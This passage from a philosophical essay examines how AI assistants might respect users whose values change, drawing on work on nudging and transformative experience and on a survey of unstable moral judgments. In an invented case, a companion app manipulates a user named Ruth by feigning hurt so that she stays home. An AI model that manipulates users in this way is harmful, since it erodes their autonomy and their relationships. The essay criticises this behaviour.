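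The reply is less useful to a developer who has to supply the actual numbers. Carroll and colleagues sketch a procedure for learning each reward function from people already in the relevant cognitive state, much as Pettigrew would consult a survey of parents. This could show how parents score parenthood, but not what score a childless person should give it, unless that person is willing to adopt the parents' verdict.

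### How far people's answers shift within days

The model is also vague about when a person has changed. Carroll and colleagues informally define someone's reward function as whatever the best available learning technique would output for them at that moment. They would prefer not to count hunger or a passing mood as a change in reward function, but current techniques don't separate these from preferences. Someone who answers differently on Thursday than on Tuesday may appear to have new preferences.

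In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens with one kind of moral judgment. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of child dependants and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes. People could complete up to five sessions, which were about two days apart on average. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, with the features and patients randomly reordered so that participants would not remember them. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

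Participants departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were more consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the trade-offs were harder. These figures combine repeats within a single session with repeats several days apart, so they don't show how far anyone's values moved between sessions. A better indication comes from the simple statistical models that the researchers fitted to each person's answers in each session. The models agreed less often as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak, at −0.12.

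Unstable participants were harder to predict. The researchers divided people at the median on both measures, and 147 were stable on both while 153 were unstable on both. AI models trained on one person's answers had error rates about 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. For a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points. In three of four tests, errors for the unstable group also increased with the number of questions since training.

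Five sessions took a little over eight days on average. The study was not meant to transform anyone, and no AI system was trying to influence the answers. It is therefore evidence about the feedback developers collect, and reveals little about the changes that interest Paul. It does suggest a practical problem for ParetoUD, because if a learning technique mistook noisy answers for new reward functions, each of those functions could rule out a policy.

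Even the steadiest participants came to rely somewhat more on whichever feature they cared about most. They may have been working out what they thought, or they may have been getting tired. An assistant should probably follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but a record of choices looks the same in both cases. Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend asking people for their reasons as well. This is also difficult, because the research Kanwal and Tran review suggests that people often form their preferences while answering, and that the wording and order of the questions affect those preferences.

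## Which of a person's values should an AI system serve?

Suppose an AI system could measure people's values perfectly, without the noise that Keswani and colleagues found in their surveys. It would still have to decide which values to act on when a person's present and future selves disagree. An invented case helps to compare the main answers. Ruth spends most evenings with friends and doesn't much like being alone. Her AI assistant could recommend a companion app, an AI system that she would talk to every day. People like Ruth who start using it come to value solitude more and human company less. On a scale from 0 to 10, she rates the options like this:

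| | Adopt the companion | Decline it |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth now** | 2 | 6 |
| **Ruth after adopting** | 9 | 3 |

If she declines, her ratings stay as they are. Her present values count against the app, but the values she would acquire favour it. An assistant that always followed present values could never encourage a change its user did not already want. If it always followed later values instead, it would have a reason to make users satisfied by any means available.

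### Approval after the fact

Policymakers faced a version of this problem before AI developers did. In their book *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. For example, a cafeteria might list its healthy dishes first because people tend to pick what they see first. Thaler and Sunstein held that a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2023) explains that this judgement is hypothetical, and that the nudger works out what the person would say afterwards if they had all the relevant evidence, unlimited time to reflect and no irrational habits of thought.

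This standard works well for someone who wants to eat healthily but gives in to temptation. It doesn't help with Ruth. If the assistant talks her into the app, she will approve, because she will then rate it 9 and the alternative 3. If it talks her out of the app, she will also approve, because she will rate the alternative 6 and the app 2. More evidence and reflection would not remove the conflict, since neither version of Ruth is making a mistake.

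Paul and Sunstein wrote about such cases in 2019, and readers disagree about what they concluded. Pettigrew reads their paper as a criticism of the standard, because a person may approve of a nudge only because it changed their values. Fabian and Dold, in *Agentic preferences* (2022), read it as a defence of the standard, with a nudge justified as long as people assent to it afterwards. Paul and Sunstein's later article, *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), falls between these readings. It finds some merit in treating choosers' own judgements as authoritative, but calls the standard "indeterminate" for transformative choices because people might be happy either way. It adds that criteria of welfare may be able to settle the matter, though there are serious questions about whether the options can be compared.

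Under a welfare criterion, evidence beyond Ruth's ratings would matter, such as whether users of the app sleep worse or lose touch with people who would help them in a crisis. But someone would have to decide what counts as welfare. Ruth now thinks that seeing less of her friends is a loss in itself, but she would not think so later.

Relying on approval after the fact could also justify crude methods. *Nudging for Changing Selves* (2021), a short piece by Pettigrew on Open for Debate, points out that a government could use subliminal messages or emotional blackmail to get someone to adopt a child, and the new parent might still be glad that it did. One safeguard is to ask people whether they are glad to have been nudged, not only whether they like the result. This protects those who would rather make their own mistakes. It would protect Ruth less well, because months with a companion might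 also change how much she minds being steered.

Some critics doubt that nudges change preferences. One of them, quoted by Collins in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, discusses a patient called Thomas, who will be happy with his decision whether his doctor steers him towards an operation or away from it. The critic thinks Sunstein is wrong to treat the nudge as causing a new preference, because the doctor may only be directing Thomas's attention to the operation's benefits. The assistant's recommendation might likewise only direct Ruth's attention to the app's benefits. But the app itself would then change her values, and an assistant that can predict this change shares some responsibility for it.

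### Approval before and after

An obvious fix is to let the assistant encourage a choice only if the person approves of it both before and after making it. Ruth now prefers to decline the app, so the assistant may not encourage her to adopt it. It may encourage her to decline, because she approves of declining now and would still approve later. The rule therefore favours whichever option leaves a person's values unchanged.

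The rule would also block some valuable changes. Pettigrew's main example is a happily child-free person who would come to prize parenthood after adopting a child. The rule forbids the government to nudge this person towards adoption, however much they would later value it. A shy student who dislikes the idea of a drama club, but would flourish in one, would get no encouragement either. This drawback is smaller than it looks, because the rule limits only what the assistant may push for. Ruth can still adopt the app if she wants to, and an assistant can still help people who already want to change, such as Callard's aspiring wine lover. The rule forbids persuading people against their present judgement, which seems reasonable when the assistant's maker may profit from the result.

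Pettigrew rejects the rule for the opposite reason, that it permits too much. He imagines someone who rates parenthood at 128 and a child-free life at 120, but who would rate them at 12 and 8 after becoming a parent. This person prefers parenthood at both times, so the rule permits the nudge. Yet the nudge moves them from a life they would have rated at 120 to one they rate at 12.

The same thing could happen with a companion app. Suppose Ruth now rated adopting the app at 7 and declining it at 6, but would rate them at 2 and 1 after adopting it. She would prefer adopting it both before and after, even though it made her miserable, perhaps because the app had convinced her that she couldn't cope without it. Comparing the two options at each moment misses the fall in how she rates her life.

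### Weighting present and future selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew instead proposes combining the values of a person's different selves. On this view, a person decides on behalf of all their past, present and future selves, much as a state acts on behalf of citizens who disagree. A self's ratings at one moment are its "local" utilities. The decision should rest on "global" utilities, which are weighted averages of the local ones.

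In a simplified version, present Ruth gets a weight of *w* and later Ruth gets the rest:

adopting = 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 7*w*

declining = 6*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 3*w*

Adopting and declining score equally at *w* = 0.6. Adopting scores higher if present Ruth has less weight than that, and declining scores higher if she has more.

Pettigrew's own theory gives a different result because it counts only the ratings of selves that exist in the outcome being rated. The Ruth who would give declining a 3 exists only if she adopts the app, so that rating doesn't count. Declining therefore scores 6 whatever the weights are, and adopting wins only if 9 − 7*w* is greater than 6, so *w* must be below 3/7, or about 0.43. At equal weights, adopting wins by 5.5 to 4.5 in the simplified version, but declining wins by 6 to 5.5 in Pettigrew's theory.

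The difference matters if an AI system can shape the later self. In the simplified version, the app could raise the relative score of adopting it by making later Ruth dread life without it. If she came to rate declining at 0 instead of 3, adopting would score higher at any weight below about 0.69. In Pettigrew's theory, her dread of a life she isn't living has no effect.

Either version still favours an app that makes its users more enthusiastic. In Pettigrew's illustrative numbers, the child-free person rates parenthood at 8 and the child-free life at 12 before adopting a child, but would rate parenthood at 128 afterwards. This later enthusiasm outweighs the present preference even if the present self gets three quarters of the weight, because parenthood then scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, against 12 for the child-free life. Pettigrew accepts that the government could then legitimately nudge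 this person to become a parent, provided that the later self also gives most weight to its own values.

Ruth's ten-point scale rules out a score like 128, but it doesn't show that a 9 from later Ruth means as much as a 9 from Ruth now. Carroll and colleagues raised the same problem about adding up scores from different selves. A weighted average also depends on this comparison.

Pettigrew gives only partial guidance on the weights. A person must give some weight to every self, unless that self's values are morally abhorrent. They may owe more to a past self who made sacrifices for them, or to future selves whom the decision will affect disproportionately. Beyond that, they are free to give less weight to selves they don't recognise as themselves, or to spread the weight as evenly as possible.

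Even giving every year of a person's life the same weight can lead to surprising advice. Suppose Ruth expects to live to 80 and has always had her present values. An assistant that weighted her years equally would favor adopting the app until she is about 34, and declining it after that. This makes some sense, since a younger Ruth would live with her new values for longer. But the advice would depend on a way of dividing up her life that she may never have considered.

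Paul's example of the contented lobotomy patient can also be used against Pettigrew's theory, which assigns weights to the values of a person's past, present and future selves. The patient's values aren't morally abhorrent, so the theory seems to require some weight for the self that the operation would produce. The person deciding could make that weight small, but a high enough rating from the later self would still outweigh their present horror. A smaller weight makes the patient's later approval count for less, but the operation would still have produced that approval.

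Pettigrew's test for nudges combines the weights with the earlier requirement of double approval, so the person's global utilities must favour the nudge both before and after it. If Ruth gives three quarters of the weight to whichever self she is at the time, the app scores 3.75 beforehand and 7.25 afterwards, while declining scores 6 both times. The app fails the first comparison, so the assistant should not push it. The app also fails the test for the miserable version of Ruth, because with the same weights it would score 5.75 beforehand, which is still below 6.

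### Who sets the weights

An assistant applying this test would have to find out what weights Ruth uses. Pettigrew thinks a nudger could learn a person's weights from what they say and have chosen before, and from what other people say and choose. If Ruth says she doesn't recognise herself in the person she would become, that is evidence that she gives that person little weight. An assistant with years of her conversations would know more about her weights than most governments do.

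The assistant might also think Ruth's weights are unreasonable. Pettigrew discusses someone who cares so little about their retired self that they won't make even a modest extra pension contribution. If they hold this view because someone misled them about the arguments, and would drop it if they heard the real ones, a nudge towards saving is legitimate. If they know the arguments and disagree, Pettigrew thinks the nudger should respect their view, even if neglecting one's future self is partly a moral failing. By the same reasoning, an assistant could correct Ruth's false beliefs about the app, but it should not replace her weights with its own, even if its own are better.

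Often a person will have no weights to discover. In such cases, Pettigrew considers a nudge legitimate if the person would, on reflection, settle on weights that favour it. He rejects nudges that fill the gap with values the person would not have chosen, because they let a government shape its citizens' ends, and he compares them to compulsory party propaganda in schools. He suggests that this objection may extend to any actor with great power over a person's life. He does not discuss AI, but a company whose companion talks to Ruth every day could well be such an actor.

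### Judging how the change happens

The tests so far compare how Ruth rates each life. Another approach is to judge how her values changed, but it is hard to say which influences are legitimate. Nora Ammann calls this "the problem of legitimate value change".

Outside influence alone can't make a change illegitimate, because everyone gets some of their values from family, friends and society. Many liberal philosophers therefore say that people are autonomous if, on reflection, they endorse both their ends and the way they came to have them. Pettigrew notes that a nudge into parenthood can pass this test, since the new parent may endorse both their new ends and the nudge. A manipulative companion's influence on Ruth would also pass if the companion had changed what she was willing to endorse.

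Suppose Ruth could arrive at the same ratings, 9 and 3, in two ways. In the first, the app tells her that many users come to see less of their friends. She tries it for a month, keeps some evenings free for other people, notices how she feels and decides to continue. In the second, the app learns that she stays in if it sounds hurt when she is about to go out, so it sounds hurt more and more often. In both cases, Ruth is later equally content and approves of what happened.

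The difference has to come from facts that her approval can't alter, such as what the app concealed, what its developer trained it to maximise, and whether she could have stopped along the way. Fabian and Dold's account helps to explain why these facts matter. They argue that people form preferences worth respecting by choosing, noticing how the choice feels, and adjusting. Their example is a would-be astronaut who keeps skipping gym training but loves a course in astrochemistry. If missing the training doesn't upset this person, a research job on Earth may suit them better. The first version of the app leaves Ruth free to learn this way, but the second interferes with the feelings she would have learned from by making her feel guilty about her evenings out.

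Judging the process also avoids part of the difficulty that Paul identified. Ruth can't know beforehand what it would be like to prefer the companion to her friends, but she doesn't have to rate that life to say now that she would accept a change that came from an open trial and object to one that came from pretended hurt. A developer could act on her answer.

A good process can still lead to a bad result, since Ruth might become isolated after an honest trial and stop minding. Under Fabian and Dold's full theory, this would count against the app, because the theory also ties the right kind of preference to well-being, which includes a need to feel loved and to belong. That is a substantive view about what is good for people, and someone who valued solitude highly could reject it.

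Fabian and Dold also give a reason to distrust satisfaction figures. Other researchers had proposed smaller cafeteria plates to correct a visual illusion that leads people to take too much food, and reported that customers were just as satisfied. Fabian and Dold reply that plate size also signals how much it is normal to eat, so the smaller plates may have introduced a bias instead of removing one. The customers' satisfaction doesn't show which explanation is right. High ratings from an AI companion's long-term users would have the same weakness.

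### Choosing for oneself and for someone else

Ruth could also adopt the app out of curiosity about the person who enjoys her own company, a reason Paul calls revelation. Paul offers this reason to the person who will live with the choice. As Rushton relays her view in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, authentic living includes learning to live with the effects of "one's choices for oneself", and hardship can be revealing too. Paul doesn't say what revelation would mean for an AI developer, but her account suggests that this reason doesn't simply transfer from Ruth to the developer. If the developer decides, Ruth still discovers what the new life is like, but not what it is like to have chosen it. The developer discovers neither and bears none of the hardship.

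Making revelation an AI system's objective would be worse. Paul values revelation whether the new life is pleasant or painful, so a system rewarded for it could score well by repeatedly transforming its users, even if they fared badly. Ruth's curiosity can give her a reason to change, but a company can't cite curiosity on her behalf to justify changing her.

People sometimes have to make transformative choices for others. The parents of a deaf child may have to decide about a cochlear implant before the child can have a view. Ruth is an adult, and the assistant can ask her, so it has much less justification for deciding on her behalf.

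The assistant might still have data on millions of other users, and could try to predict Ruth's decision instead of asking her. Ratings from people who already use the app would show that she will probably come to like it, which the example already assumes, but they can't determine how much her later approval should count. Data on how similar people decided after careful thought would be more useful, because they are evidence of the choice she would make herself.

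Pettigrew sees nothing disrespectful in using that kind of evidence. Anyone can predict that a person will choose an hour of pleasure over an hour of pain, and this doesn't make the person less free. It is harder to know whether the figures apply to Ruth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by the philosopher Sarah Moss that uses childbirth as an example. Suppose half of all mothers call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't ruled out declining one doesn't know that her own chance of finding childbirth miraculous is a half. With more data, the assistant could compare Ruth with people more like her, but some unrecorded fact, such as a recent bereavement, could still make her different from them.

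An assistant can also influence Ruth's choice. If it predicts that she will adopt the app and presents the app accordingly, her adoption will seem to confirm a prediction that the assistant helped make true. Showing her the prediction is safer. The assistant could tell her that most people with similar habits declined the app after thinking it over, and that those who adopted it saw less of their friends and were mostly content. She would still have to decide how much her future self's contentment should matter to her now.
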